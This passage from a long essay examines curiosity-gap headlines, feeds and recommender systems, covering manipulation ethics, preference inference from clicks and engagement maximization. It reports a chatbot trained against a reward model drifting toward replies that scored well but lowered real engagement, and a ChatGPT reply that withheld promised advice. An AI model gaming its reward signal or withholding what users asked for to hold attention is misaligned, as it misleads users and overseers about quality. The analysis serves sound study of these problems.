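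An estimate like this depends heavily on what counts as problematic internet use. The commission's definition covers gambling, gaming and compulsive spending as well as scrolling, and The Irish Times' *Problematic internet use should be treated as a global health concern* (2026) adds pornography and "cyberchondria", or compulsively looking up symptoms. If 4% of people had a problem with social media, 3% with games, 2% with gambling and 2% with shopping, with no overlap, the total would be 11%, but feeds would account for just over a third of it.

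José César Perales, a psychologist at the University of Granada, made a broader criticism in SMC España's *Una comisión pide que el uso problemático de internet se considere un problema* (2026). He compared "problematic internet use" to "problematic use of the urban environment", since gambling can ruin someone's life online or in a casino. He also thought the commission had too few sceptical members, selected evidence that supported its position and assumed without good grounds that an addiction model fits. These criticisms don't show that the true figure is below 10%, but the estimate provides very little evidence about how many people have trouble with feeds, and none about whether unpredictable rewards are the reason.

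### The noisy TV

In one simple case from artificial intelligence research, unpredictability alone does hold an agent's attention. Programmers sometimes reward a learning agent for "curiosity", measured by how badly it predicts what it will see next. This encourages it to explore, because new places are hard to predict and familiar ones stop being rewarding as its predictions improve. Burda and colleagues' *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) found that agents with no other reward could learn to play many Atari games.

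They also tested a well-known problem with the method by putting a television in a maze and letting the agent change the channel to a random image. The agent learns to predict what a corridor looks like after a few visits, but it can never predict the next random image. If the screen shows one of eight equally likely images, even an agent that has learned the odds perfectly gets an average of 3 bits of surprise from every press. The television drastically slowed the agents' learning, though with enough training some still reached the maze's goal consistently.

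Researchers have known about this trap since 1991, according to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021). An early solution was to reward the agent only when its prediction errors were shrinking, so that it would stop seeking out anything it couldn't learn to predict. A later method, random network distillation, rewards the agent for seeing images unlike those it has seen before. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) points out that this protects the agent from a television that shuffles a few images, but a television with an endless supply of new images could still trap it forever. A feed is similar to the second television because it also keeps supplying new images.

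People are partly like these agents. Players in the balloon game waited to see random limits that couldn't help them predict the next balloon, much as the agent presses for one more image. But people don't watch television static for long, although each frame is unpredictable. They seem to need the surprise to be about something they care about, and they may also get bored when they stop learning. They also have other goals and get hungry and tired, while an agent rewarded only for surprise has no reason to stop.

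The images in the maze were also random, whereas a feed selects posts based on what has held the viewer's attention before. Someone who would walk away from random images within a minute may watch a feed for much longer, because it can keep showing them new material on subjects they care about.

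## When serving curiosity becomes exploiting it

A feed that holds someone's attention for hours may be giving them exactly what they wanted. Novelists also keep people reading late into the night, and few readers complain. To exploit people is to take unfair advantage of them, so exploiting curiosity means gaining from someone's wish to know something in a way that is unfair to them. There are at least four tests of what makes it unfair:

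- Delivery: the content gives people less than the headline or teaser led them to expect.
- Regret: people who know what they got, and what it cost them, wish they had not chosen it.
- Deliberation: the device works by bypassing deliberation, so it would lose much of its effect on people who stopped to consider whether to go on.
- Gain at a cost: the designer gains, and the person ends up worse off than they would have been without the device.

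A ChatGPT user who asks about the promised haircut mistake and finds there isn't one probably has a complaint under all four, but most cases are less clear.

### Five hard cases

| Case | Delivery | Regret | Deliberation | Gain at a cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mystery novel read until 3 a.m. | Fair | Perhaps unfair | Perhaps unfair | Fair |
| Quiz show with advertisements before the answer | Fair | Fair | Perhaps unfair | Unfair during the break |
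| Teasing headline over an excellent article | Fair | Unfair to some readers | Perhaps unfair | Unfair to some readers |
| Honest feed that someone wishes they used less | Fair | Unfair | Perhaps unfair | Unclear |
| Reader who knows the trick and enjoys it | Fair | Fair | Unclear | Fair |

Someone who stays up late reading a novel may regret the lost sleep but not the book, so the regret test must be applied to a specific choice. The publisher has already sold the book and earns nothing extra from the late night.

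A quiz show would pause before the answer even on a channel without advertisements, because the suspense is part of the fun. If that pause would last ten seconds and the commercial break lasts three minutes, the other 2 minutes and 50 seconds are for the broadcaster's benefit. But the advertisements also pay for the programme. Viewers are worse off than if there were no break but better off than if there were no show, so the result of the gain test depends on the comparison.

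Suppose the teasing headline brings 1,000 extra people to the excellent article. Of these, 300 read to the end and are glad they did. The other 700 wanted only the missing fact and leave after 20 seconds, losing nearly four hours between them. The pleasure of the 300 may outweigh that loss, but it doesn't compensate the 700. The same headline can therefore serve some readers and exploit others, and the delivery test doesn't detect this because the article delivers what the headline promised.

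A woman might use the honest feed to follow only her friends and a knitting group. She likes the posts, but spends 40 minutes a day on them and wishes it were 15. Only the regret test clearly counts against the feed, and regret is an unreliable guide. Bernheim (2016) objects in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* that relying on regret arbitrarily favours people's later view of a choice over their earlier one. People can also regret sensible choices, such as trying a new channel that turns out to be dull.

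A reader who enjoys a headline's trick is like someone watching a magician. Another reader might understand the trick just as well but click with irritation, wishing it didn't work on her, because knowing how a trick works doesn't always protect people from it.

### Theories of manipulation

The deliberation test resembles philosophical accounts of manipulation, which philosophers usually distinguish from rational persuasion and coercion. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence people's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. They think its deepest harm is to people's autonomy.

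Most curiosity gap headlines wouldn't count as exploitation, because readers can see that something is missing. A personalized feed fits the definition better, since users can't easily discover that software chose a post because similar posts had kept them scrolling.

In *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026), the philosopher Robert Noggle points out that nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips seem manipulative even though they are usually obvious to their targets. A reader irritated by an obvious attempt to exploit their curiosity is in a similar position.

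Noggle's own account doesn't require the influence to be hidden. In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), he argued that manipulators try to make people's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, and attention does if someone gives too much of it to something that matters little to the choice. Many curiosity devices fit this description well because they draw attention to a question without making its answer any more valuable. By Noggle's standard, an honest headline could therefore be manipulative. But it is hard to say how much attention a question deserves, especially when the reader only wants to be entertained.

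In 2025, Noggle extended the account to cover pressure as well as trickery. He now holds that manipulation works by inducing a mistake, which can be a faulty belief or emotion, or a choice against one's better judgement. Such a choice could include watching past a cliffhanger after deciding to go to bed. Critics question whether pressure always works this way, and whether calling the result a mistake explains why people feel violated by manipulation.

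Manipulation isn't always wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that playing on people's emotions in a drama, or misdirecting an opponent in a game, may not be wrong at all. It also reports Patricia Greenspan's view that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a relationship. Her view helps explain why the same omission can be welcome in one place and objectionable in another. People who buy a mystery are asking to be kept guessing, whereas a chatbot that holds back part of its answer about a haircut is withholding advice the user asked for.

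An engagement optimizer can select a manipulative design without anyone intending it. Some philosophers conclude that this isn't really manipulation. Others say that manipulation doesn't require intent, or that carelessness about how an influence works is enough. On the last view, a publisher could be manipulating readers by accident if it keeps whichever headline wins its A/B tests and never asks whether readers have a good reason to click. That seems right, since readers lose the same amount of time whether or not anyone meant them to.

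### Benefits people could have had anyway

In *Ethics of the Attention Economy*, Bhargava and Velasquez (2020) argue that social media companies wrong users by addicting them. In their view, addiction harms users in a way that is demeaning and exploitative, and companies have a strong incentive to cause addiction because they sell users' attention. They acknowledge that social media has benefits, but say these can't justify the harm because people could have them without addiction.

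Their conclusion applies only to people who are addicted, and the TikTok experiments in the last section are evidence against treating heavy use as a standard addiction. But their point about benefits doesn't depend on addiction, and it suggests a better test than the original four, which is whether the company could have given people the same benefit without the device.

ChatGPT could have named the haircut mistake in its first reply, and the user would have lost nothing. A mystery novelist who names the murderer on the first page takes away most of what the reader paid for. The quiz show could keep its ten-second pause and put the advertisements after the answer, though it might then earn less.

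Even this test can't settle every case. A summary headline could have given the 700 readers the one fact they wanted, but it might also have led some of the 300 who loved the article to skip the article. An editor could try to serve both groups by stating the fact and explaining why the article is still worth reading.

### The case for the click

These tests may undervalue what people get from clicking, because relief from curiosity is a benefit in itself. Someone who has wondered for years how a magic trick works gains something from learning the secret, even if they never perform the trick.

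The argument is weaker when the headline creates the curiosity that the article relieves. In the earlier example of the actor and his brother, the reader spends a minute removing discomfort that the headline caused. Someone who was already wondering gains some relief, but this reader benefits overall only if the wondering was enjoyable or the article offered something else.

People may also value diversion more than they admit. Bernheim says he may be tempted to give survey answers that reflect well on his character, and that people can talk themselves into believing such answers. He also questions economists' common assumption that plans made in advance reveal what people really want. Perhaps people are happiest living in the moment, and think too much when they plan. He suspects economists who favour long-term plans may be successful workaholics who want everyone else to be like them. He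 makes an exception for substance addiction, where he thinks evidence about the brain justifies a different conclusion.

A viewer who planned to study Italian but watched three episodes of a drama instead may have had the better evening, even if they regret it later. People's regrets can be wrong, but that doesn't mean their clicks are a reliable guide to what is good for them.

In American Compass' *attention economy author discussion*, a writer points out that all writers try to lure people on to the next sentence and the next page, much as Facebook does with a new feature. That is a good reason to reject any test that condemns every attempt to hold attention. But a reader who enjoys a sentence has gained something before turning the page, while a teaser may offer nothing until the reader clicks.

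The last argument is that overriding people's choices is paternalistic. An essay from the Prindle Institute applies Tocqueville's warning against making the state the steward of people's interests to restrictions on social media and online games. Critics can also be snobbish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Sarah Skwire's complaint that two well-known economists were too quick to see manipulation when people poorer than themselves made choices the economists considered irrational. Someone who despises celebrity gossip could easily make the same mistake about its readers.

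These are serious objections to bans, but an editor who adds the missing fact to a headline doesn't override anyone's choice. A publisher might reply that every headline influences readers somehow, so it may as well use the one that gets the most clicks. The encyclopedia has a counterexample to a similar defence of nudges. Passengers in a crowded subway car can't avoid bumping into each other, but a man who deliberately bumps a rival job candidate out of the door has still wronged him.

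### The inner rational self

The regret and deliberation tests both compare what people choose with what they would prefer on reflection. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, doubt that such a preference always exists. They criticise what they call preference purification, in which an economist treats some of a person's conflicting choices as mistakes and tries to work out what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

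In one experiment they cite, workers chose snacks to be delivered a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often than those who chose after lunch. The time of choosing seems a poor reason to want a different snack next week. But the inconsistency doesn't show whether the mistake was choosing the healthy snack or the unhealthy one.

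Perfect reasoning might not settle the question either. Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. They give him Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. This "SuperReasoner" knows everything about how each option would taste and affect his health, but he may still be unable to rank them by reasoning. If so, he makes no error by taking whichever is at the front. They conclude that purification assumes a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to believe such an agent exists.

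Curiosity makes purification even harder. A reader with complete information would already know what the two lesbians got, so they would have no reason to click. To purify the choice, an economist would have to imagine someone who knows how rewarding the answer is but doesn't know the answer.

Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, replies that purification can rely on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than on an ideal reasoning process. Suppose someone intends to be asleep by 11, knows another episode would make this impossible, and intends to watch it anyway. We can see that those attitudes conflict without imagining an inner self. But the viewer could resolve the conflict by giving up either the episode or the early night, so coherence alone doesn't show which they should prefer.

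### Welfare without true preferences

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to assess welfare from choices alone, without assuming any preferences behind them. They separate the options, X, from ancillary conditions, d, such as the time of the decision or how someone presents the options. If C(X, d) is the set of options a person is willing to choose under those conditions, their rule is roughly:

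x is better than y if y is never in C(X, d) when x is available

Suppose a viewer can go to bed, watch the next episode or watch random clips.

| When the viewer chooses | Bed or episode | Episode or clips | Bed or clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noon, planning the evening | Bed | Episode | Bed |
| 11 p.m., after a cliffhanger | Episode | Episode | Bed |

The viewer never chooses the clips, so the rule ranks both bed and the episode above them. It doesn't rank bed against the episode, because the viewer's choice between them depends on the time. Some people would trust the choice made at noon, when there was less temptation, and others would trust the choice made at 11 p.m., when the viewer could feel how much the episode mattered. Bernheim and Rangel say that choices alone can't settle that dispute.

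They do allow analysts to exclude situations that confuse or manipulate people. If the cliffhanger counts as manipulation, only the choice made at noon remains, and that choice was to go to bed. But someone still has to decide what counts as manipulation, which was the original question. Infante and colleagues regard excluding choices like this as similar to purification.

Bernheim later proposed disregarding a choice on narrower grounds, namely that the person misunderstood what they would get. In his example, a woman chooses a closed box because she wrongly remembers that it contains bananas. It contains pears, and she would have preferred the apples in the other box. A reader deceived by a headline is in much the same position. A reader of an honest teaser may not be, because she is aware that she doesn't know the answer, though she may overestimate how interesting it will be.

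The woman can look inside the boxes and choose again, but a reader who has seen the answer is no longer curious. A fairer check would be to tell new readers how earlier readers rated the article, without revealing the answer, and see how many still click.

### What survives the objection

Even if Infante and colleagues are right, deceptive headlines still mislead readers about what an article contains. A critic can point this out without claiming to know what readers want deep down.

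The complaint about needless withholding also holds in most cases. Infante and colleagues accept that someone who pays more than necessary for the same electricity because of confusing tariffs has probably made a mistake. Similarly, a person who wants one fact would presumably rather read it in the headline than spend 20 seconds looking for it. The exception is someone who enjoys being teased, because the two headlines offer them different things.

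If choices depend on context and there is no stable preference behind them, a critic can't claim that a viewer who watched another episode really wanted to go to bed. The streaming service can't claim that the viewer really wanted the episode either, because a click made in a context designed to produce clicks is no better evidence of a stable preference than any other choice.

Infante and colleagues would rather respect people's choices without looking for the preferences behind them, and they point to Sugden's "opportunity criterion" as one way to do so. For the woman with the knitting feed, this might mean offering a 15-minute limit that she can turn on or off. She might turn it on at noon and off at 11 p.m., and there may be no fact about which choice reflected what she really wanted.

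## Why a click is weak evidence of preference

Suppose people do have considered preferences about at least some of what they read and watch. A system that records only their clicks would still have trouble finding out what those preferences are. The argument runs as follows:

1. People click before they know what the content will be worth to them.
2. They may click because they want to know something, and not only because they expect the content to be good.
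3. A learner, meaning a system that infers values from choices, credits everything that made people click to the value of the item.
4. The learner therefore overrates items that provoke curiosity.

### What people know when they click

People usually know more than the first step suggests. They get some information from the headline, the thumbnail and the publisher's name, and regular readers learn which sources disappoint. In the simple learning model from the discussion of feeds, with a learning rate of 0.2, a reader who expects 3 units of value from a site's articles but gets 1 unit each time will expect only 1.2 after ten articles. Teasers that work by raising false hopes should therefore become less effective, and the falling clicks on Upworthy's stories may be an example.

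By then, though, the learner has recorded ten clicks. A feed also keeps showing the reader posts from accounts they have never seen. Experience corrects only the reader's expectations. Someone can be sure that an answer will be useless and still want it, like the lottery players who paid to see their results early.

Users might also stop clicking in order to train the system. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) analyses how much foresight people need to align a recommendation algorithm with their own interests. A person who took into account that clicking one teaser would bring twenty more would often leave it alone. In the paper's model, however, people make a fully rational decision about whether to engage, and impulse affects only how long they stay. Curiosity gap headlines influence the decision to engage, so the model may overestimate how well people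 can protect themselves.

### Wanting to know as a reason to click

Wanting to know is arguably a preference too, so the value of an article should include any relief it brings. But the second step requires only that the pull before the click can be larger than everything the reader gets afterwards. The balloon players who felt worse after looking are some evidence for this, as are the students who clicked fewer of the pens once they had imagined the result.

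If curiosity is a generally useful habit, as Bennett and colleagues suggest, the items that provoke the most curiosity will often be good ones. The learner would then rank many items correctly but still overestimate how good the teasing ones are.

### What the learner credits to the item

A system can forecast clicks accurately without distinguishing between people's reasons for clicking. If a teaser gets 73 clicks per 100 views, 73 is the right forecast, but it is a mistake to read that number as a measure of what users value. Morewedge and colleagues give an example from retirement saving. People save more when deductions come out of future raises than out of present income. An algorithm trained on the first arrangement would therefore estimate a stronger preference for saving than one trained on the second, even if the people were the same.

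A learner could avoid this by giving curiosity a term of its own. Li and Tuzhilin (2026), in *When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?*, built a recommender that does so. It calculates curiosity from a user's viewing history. A video gets a high curiosity score if it is some distance from what the user has watched, but the user has seen enough nearby to notice that something is missing. The calculated scores correlated at 0.60 with the curiosity that 283 people reported about 15 films each. The system then ranks videos by:

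score = (1 − m) × predicted relevance + m × w × curiosity

The platform chooses m, the overall weight on curiosity. The other weight, w, measures how strongly a particular user's past engagement rose with curiosity when predicted relevance stayed the same.

In 2021, Li and Tuzhilin spent a month testing this on 516,201 users of a large Asian video platform. It raised the clickthrough rate by 2.75 percentage points and the share of recommendations that users watched to the end by 1.97 points, which suggests that most of the extra clicks didn't lead to immediate disappointment. The reported gain in viewing time is harder to explain. It was 0.71 minutes per recommendation, or 71 minutes per 100 recommendations. The videos averaged about three minutes, so the 2.75 extra clicks per 100 recommendations would account for only about 8 of those minutes, unless the figure includes whatever people watched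 next.

The platform has kept the system, which estimates curiosity separately and uses the estimate to recommend more of what provokes curiosity. This may be good for users, since the recommendations were also more varied in offline tests. But Li and Tuzhilin didn't ask users whether they were glad they had watched.

### Two items and a teaser

A small example shows how large the error can be. Item A is worth 2 units to a reader after reading, and item B is worth 1. Both figures include any relief from curiosity. B has a teaser that adds 2 units to its pull at the moment of choice, so B's total pull is 3 against A's 2. With β = 1, the Boltzmann model gives:

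P(B) = exp(3) / (exp(3) + exp(2)) = 73%

The learner uses only the clicks and has no term for the teaser. The natural logarithm of 73/27 is about 1, so the learner estimates that B is worth 1 unit more than A. B is actually worth 1 unit less, and the 2-unit error equals the teaser's effect.

More data doesn't correct the error. The 95% confidence interval for B's advantage runs from about 0.6 to 1.4 after 100 choices, from 0.96 to 1.04 after 10,000, and from 0.996 to 1.004 after a million. The true figure of −1 is outside all three, and the learner becomes more certain of the wrong answer as the interval shrinks.

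Adjusting β doesn't help either. As in the earlier example with the tutorials, it only rescales the inferred difference:

| Assumed β | Inferred value of B minus A | True value of B minus A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +2 | −1 |
| 1 | +1 | −1 |
| 3 | +0.33 | −1 |

No positive β makes the inferred difference negative. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves more generally that if everything else in the Boltzmann model is right, a wrong β only rescales the inferred values and keeps their order. No other kind of error in the model has this guarantee.

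The choice of β does affect how quickly the learner goes wrong. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types* (2022) shows that when a person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of their true values falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. In this example, if the analyst assumes β = 1, the true values imply a 27% chance of choosing B, so one click on B is only weak evidence against them. At β = 3, they imply a chance of less than 5%, so the same click is strong evidence against them. Assuming a low β is therefore more cautious when there are only a few clicks, but with a million clicks it gives the wrong order by a wider margin.

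Curiosity therefore biases the record rather than just adding noise. Without the teaser, noise would make the reader choose B 27% of the time, but A would still win most of the choices and the learner would get the order right. Reducing the noise would improve the learner's data in that case, but with the teaser it makes the data worse, because if the reader's own β rose from 1 to 3, they would choose B 95% of the time.

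The order reverses only when B's teaser adds more than the difference in value between A and B. A teaser that added half a unit would leave A ahead, with B overrated by half a unit. If A had an equally strong teaser, the learner would rank A and B correctly, but it would still overrate both compared with an item that has no teaser, or with closing the app.

### Exploration, curiosity and noise

People also click on something to find out whether it is worth returning to. Suppose the student with the Friday exam now has time for two videos. As before, the familiar teacher's videos add 5 marks each, and the new teacher's add either 9 or none, with equal chances. Watching the familiar teacher twice gives her 10 marks. If she tries the new teacher first, she gets 4.5 marks on average from that video. She can then pick the better teacher for the second, which gives her another 7 on average, for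 a total of 11.5.

She should therefore click on the new teacher's video, even though it is worth less on average than the familiar one. A learner that took her click as a measure of the video's value would wrongly rank it above the familiar one, much as it did with the teaser. But she clicked for the information, and she would make the same choice on reflection. Her second choice, once she knows what the new teacher is like, is much better evidence of how much she values the video.

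| Reason for the click | What a learner should infer | Where better evidence would come from |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | The item might be good, and it was worth finding out | Whether the user comes back |
| Curiosity | The user wanted an answer | Ratings after reading, or clicks when the headline gives the answer |
| Noise | Very little | The average of many choices |

You can't tell from one click which row applies. Suppose A is worth 2 and someone clicks on B. B may be worth 3, or it may be worth 1 with another 2 added either by curiosity or by information useful for later choices. All three explanations give the click a probability of 73%, so it doesn't change their relative odds. The click is evidence against B being worth 1 and the person clicking by accident, because in that case they would click on B only 27% of the time.

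A longer record of clicks helps identify exploration, which should fade once the person knows the source. The Horizon task uses a similar principle to separate exploration from noise, by varying how many choices are left. Curiosity is harder to separate from enjoyment because every new teaser can provoke it again. In the record, someone who clicks on fifty of a site's teasers out of curiosity looks much like someone who loves the site.

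### The inversion problem

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023) describes the general difficulty. An inversion problem arises when the goal depends on a mental state, such as a preference, but the data record only behaviour. Inferring the mental state from the behaviour requires a theory of how the mental state produces it.

Their example is a "smart" pantry that observes what its owner eats and orders more of it. It keeps milk in stock and introduces the owner to foods they turn out to like. But the owner can't resist Doritos, and used to cope by keeping only a few small bags in the house. The pantry records that the Doritos always disappear and gradually replaces the small bags with large ones, so the owner ends up eating far more than they want to. The manufacturer makes its money by selling pantries, so it has no reason to want this.

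More data would help the pantry predict what its owner will eat, but not work out what they want to eat. Kleinberg et al. compare behavioural data to sonar, where the time an echo takes to return can be converted into a distance only by applying the physics of sound in water. They think clicks only seem easier to interpret than echoes.

Someone who empties a bag of Doritos from their pantry has eaten Doritos before and knows what they are getting. A person who clicks on a teaser may have just as much trouble with self-control, and they also don't know what they will get, so the click is even harder to interpret as a sign of preference than the empty bag.

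Kleinberg et al. point out that past choices can also understate how much people would enjoy variety, because people tend to explore too little. A learner that simply gave less weight to every click on something unfamiliar would make this error worse.

Kleinberg et al. use "preferences" to mean what people would choose if they deliberated more, and they accept that nobody can hope to measure "true" preferences. Their argument requires only that people act differently on impulse than after some thought, as the pantry's owner showed by buying small bags. It doesn't require the search for an inner rational self that Infante and colleagues criticised, although inferring a mental state may sound like such a search.

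### Learning from the wrong model of a person

Researchers have studied this kind of error in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. A model of the person is misspecified if its assumptions about how they choose are wrong.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives an example that is close to clickbait. Flashy packaging draws a shopper to an expensive packet of peanuts, and they buy it without noticing a cheaper packet with more peanuts on the same shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. In simulations, wrong assumptions about what people had considered often didn't change what the robot did next, but in the worst cases the robot inferred the opposite of what it should have. The paper also proves that some of these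 errors cancel out on average if errors in either direction are equally likely. Teasers are unlikely to meet that condition, since publishers write them to push people towards clicking.

Temptation can mislead a learner in the same way. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a simulated person who ate at a donut store twice and a vegetarian cafe once. A standard model inferred that the person preferred donuts and treated the cafe visit as noise. The paper's model allowed for people who plan to eat at the cafe but give in when they pass the donut store. It gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the cafe, which is a weak conclusion from only three meals, but the opposite of the standard model's. It could reach this conclusion because it used the person's whole route, which can show that they set out for the cafe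 before buying a donut.

In an example from Steinhardt and Evans, a woman has nine days to finish a tedious task that she cares about, and puts it off until the last day. After six days, a learning algorithm that models her as rational apart from random noise assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she does it, the algorithm attributes the whole episode to noise, and its estimate returns to roughly where it began. An algorithm that allows for procrastination never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

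Steinhardt and Evans also explain why good forecasts don't expose the error. Suppose someone does a boring job for 99 days to achieve something on the hundredth. A model that assumes they love boring work will correctly predict 99 of the 100 days. A more realistic model with a few small flaws could easily do worse. Engineers who judge models by how well they predict clicks may likewise keep one that mistakes curiosity for value.

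The main obstacle to inferring what people want may be a wrong model of their biases, rather than the biases themselves. In simulations reported in *Human irrationality* (2021), a person's bias sometimes helped a learner infer their goals, provided the learner knew which bias it was. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann choice, in which people choose better options more often but not always, hurt inference far more than the differences between biases did. A learner with a reasonable model of curiosity might therefore infer a good deal about people's goals from their clicks on teasers.

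Clicks alone can't establish what a person wants. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) split behaviour into a reward function, which is what a person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. They show that any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner is strange enough. Someone who always clicks on teasers could love teasers and choose perfectly, have no preferences and click by reflex, or hate teasers and always do the thing they like least.

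Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because these three are all very simple. A realistic account, in which people like some articles but also click out of curiosity and sometimes regret it, is more complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions", such as which of a person's actions count as mistakes. People make such assumptions about each other all the time and often agree on them, so the result is less hopeless than it sounds. An operator who treats every click as a sign of value is also making such an assumption.

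The problem is less worrying because the assumptions don't have to be exactly right. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found that a tiny error in the model of a person can in theory produce a huge error in the inferred values, but they had to construct such cases deliberately. Under conditions that they think many real biases satisfy, the squared error in the values is at most proportional to the error in the model, measured by KL divergence (a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ). In the two-item example, leaving out a teaser worth 2 units gives a divergence of 0.46, while leaving out one worth 0.2 units gives about 0.004. An analyst who missed only a tenth of a teaser's effect would therefore have removed most of the problem.

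### Estimating the effect of curiosity

Headline tests can provide that estimate because they change the headline and keep the article. Suppose a publisher tests B against A, first giving B a plain headline and then the teaser. B is chosen by 27% of readers with the plain headline (log odds of −1) and 73% with the teaser (log odds of +1). B is worth the same to read in both cases, so the difference of 2 must come from the presentation. If the plain headline provokes no curiosity and gives a fair idea of the article, −1 is the right estimate of how B compares with A.

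The same calculation shows roughly how strong real headlines are. In the most concrete of Upworthy's tests, the fitted model predicts that a vaguer headline raises clickthrough from 1.06% to 1.17%. That raises the log odds by about 0.1, a twentieth of the effect of B's teaser in the example. An average effect of that size would reverse the order of two articles only if they were already almost equally good, though individual headlines can have much larger effects.

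These estimates may not need a large platform's data. *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection* (2026) separates the effects of an article's stance, its rank in a list and the engagement figures shown with it, using 1,328 clicks from two experiments with the same articles. In simulations, 200 clicks were enough to estimate the effects of rank and engagement figures to within 10–20%, and the estimates improved little after about 600. A curiosity term might need more data, because headlines vary in more ways than list positions do.

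A headline test can't show why a headline worked. The Wahls title, for example, both informed people and teased them. To separate these effects, a publisher would need to know how good people expected the article to be and how good they found it.

| What the new headline does | Clicks | Expected quality | Rating after reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells interested readers what the article is about | Up | Up | Same or up |
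| Exaggerates | Up | Up | Same or down |
| Provokes curiosity | Up | Same | Same or down |

The publisher should ask one random group what they expect and measure clicks in another, because making a prediction can change what people click on.

Average ratings can also hide how little a teaser headline's extra readers liked the article, because the average includes people who would have clicked on a plain headline anyway. Suppose 200 people click on the plain headline and rate the article 7 out of 10 on average, while 300 click on the teaser and give it an average of 6. If the teaser's readers include 200 like the first group, who still give it an average of 7, the extra 100 must have given it an average of only 4.

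Time spent is a poor substitute for ratings. *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User* (2026) notes that someone may stop looking through search results because they have found a good page or because they have decided there isn't one. Likewise, a reader who leaves an article after 20 seconds may have found the fact they wanted or given up on finding it.

Li and Tuzhilin hold predicted relevance fixed when they estimate the weight to put on each user's curiosity, but the relevance model also learned from users' past behaviour. If curiosity caused some of that behaviour, the relevance score already includes part of what the curiosity term is supposed to measure.

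Search engines have solved a similar problem fairly well. People click more on results near the top of the page, even when a lower one would suit them better. Researchers measured this position bias with eye-tracking, and engineers then designed ranking algorithms that allow for it. Curiosity will be harder to correct for, because an engineer always knows where a result appeared but has to estimate how curious a headline made people. Kleinberg et al. argue that an imperfect correction is still worth having. A platform that can't tell whether a click reflects a real preference could at least avoid showing the user much more of the same content.

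## What happens when a system maximizes engagement

Overrating even a few teasers can matter, because a site's ranking puts the highest scores at the top, and overrated items are more likely to have those scores.

Suppose a site has 1,000 articles, whose values to readers follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 unit. Ten of them have a teaser that adds 2 units to their score, as in the two-item example, but are worth the same on average as the rest. Across all 1,000 articles, scores overstate value by an average of 0.02 units. Among the ten with the highest scores, the average overstatement is about 0.64 units, because about three of those ten have teasers. Those three are worth an average of 1.1 units to readers, compared with 2.8 for the other seven.

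Readers still do far better with this ranking than with a random choice. The top ten are worth about 2.3 units on average, compared with 2.7 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. But if the teasers added 4 units, they would take eight or nine of the ten places, and the average would fall to about 0.7. The average effects of wording in Upworthy's tests were much smaller than either figure, so a site that only ranks headlines its editors have written may lose little. A system that can write and test new headlines has more chances to find a strong teaser.

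Meta ran into this kind of error with a chatbot. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta couldn't measure how much engagement a reply would bring before sending it, so it trained a reward model to predict which replies people would find more engaging, then trained the chatbot to raise the predicted score. On prompts from real users, the reward model scored version 12's reply above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, compared with the usual 50% to 65% for successful versions. But in a week-long A/B test, engagement depth (how much people used the chatbot, if they used it at all) fell by 2.9%.

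Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the chatbot towards replies that the reward model couldn't score reliably. They now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning. Meta caught this error because it could compare predicted engagement with actual engagement. If some replies get more engagement than their quality warrants, the same A/B test would count a shift towards them as an improvement.

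### Longer sessions that leave people worse off

Even a company that predicted engagement perfectly could choose the wrong content. Kleinberg and colleagues model a user going through a stream of posts or videos as if the user had two minds. The reflective one decides whether to open the app, and wants to stop once the content is no longer worth the time. The impulsive one reacts faster, and sometimes moves on to the next item before the reflective one can object. Four numbers describe a session:

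- v is the average value of an item to the reflective mind, while it still wants more.
- W, the outside option, is what the user could have gained by doing something else in the time an item takes.
- q, the span, is the probability after each item that the reflective mind still wants more.
- p, the moreishness, is the probability that an item draws the user on to the next one by impulse.

In the first phase of a session, the user wants to be there. If the chance that they still want more after each item is q, this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, which is 10 items when q is 0.9. Each item gives the user value v and takes up time worth W, so the phase is worth (v − W)/(1 − q) to them on average.

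In the second phase, the user has had enough but can't leave until an item fails to trigger the impulse. They go on to one unwanted item with probability p, a second with probability p², a third with probability p³ and so on. These add up to p/(1 − p) unwanted items on average, each of which costs W and gives the reflective mind nothing. Adding the two phases together gives:

utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

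session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The table starts from content with v = 1.5, W = 1, q = 0.9 and no moreishness, and then changes either p or q.

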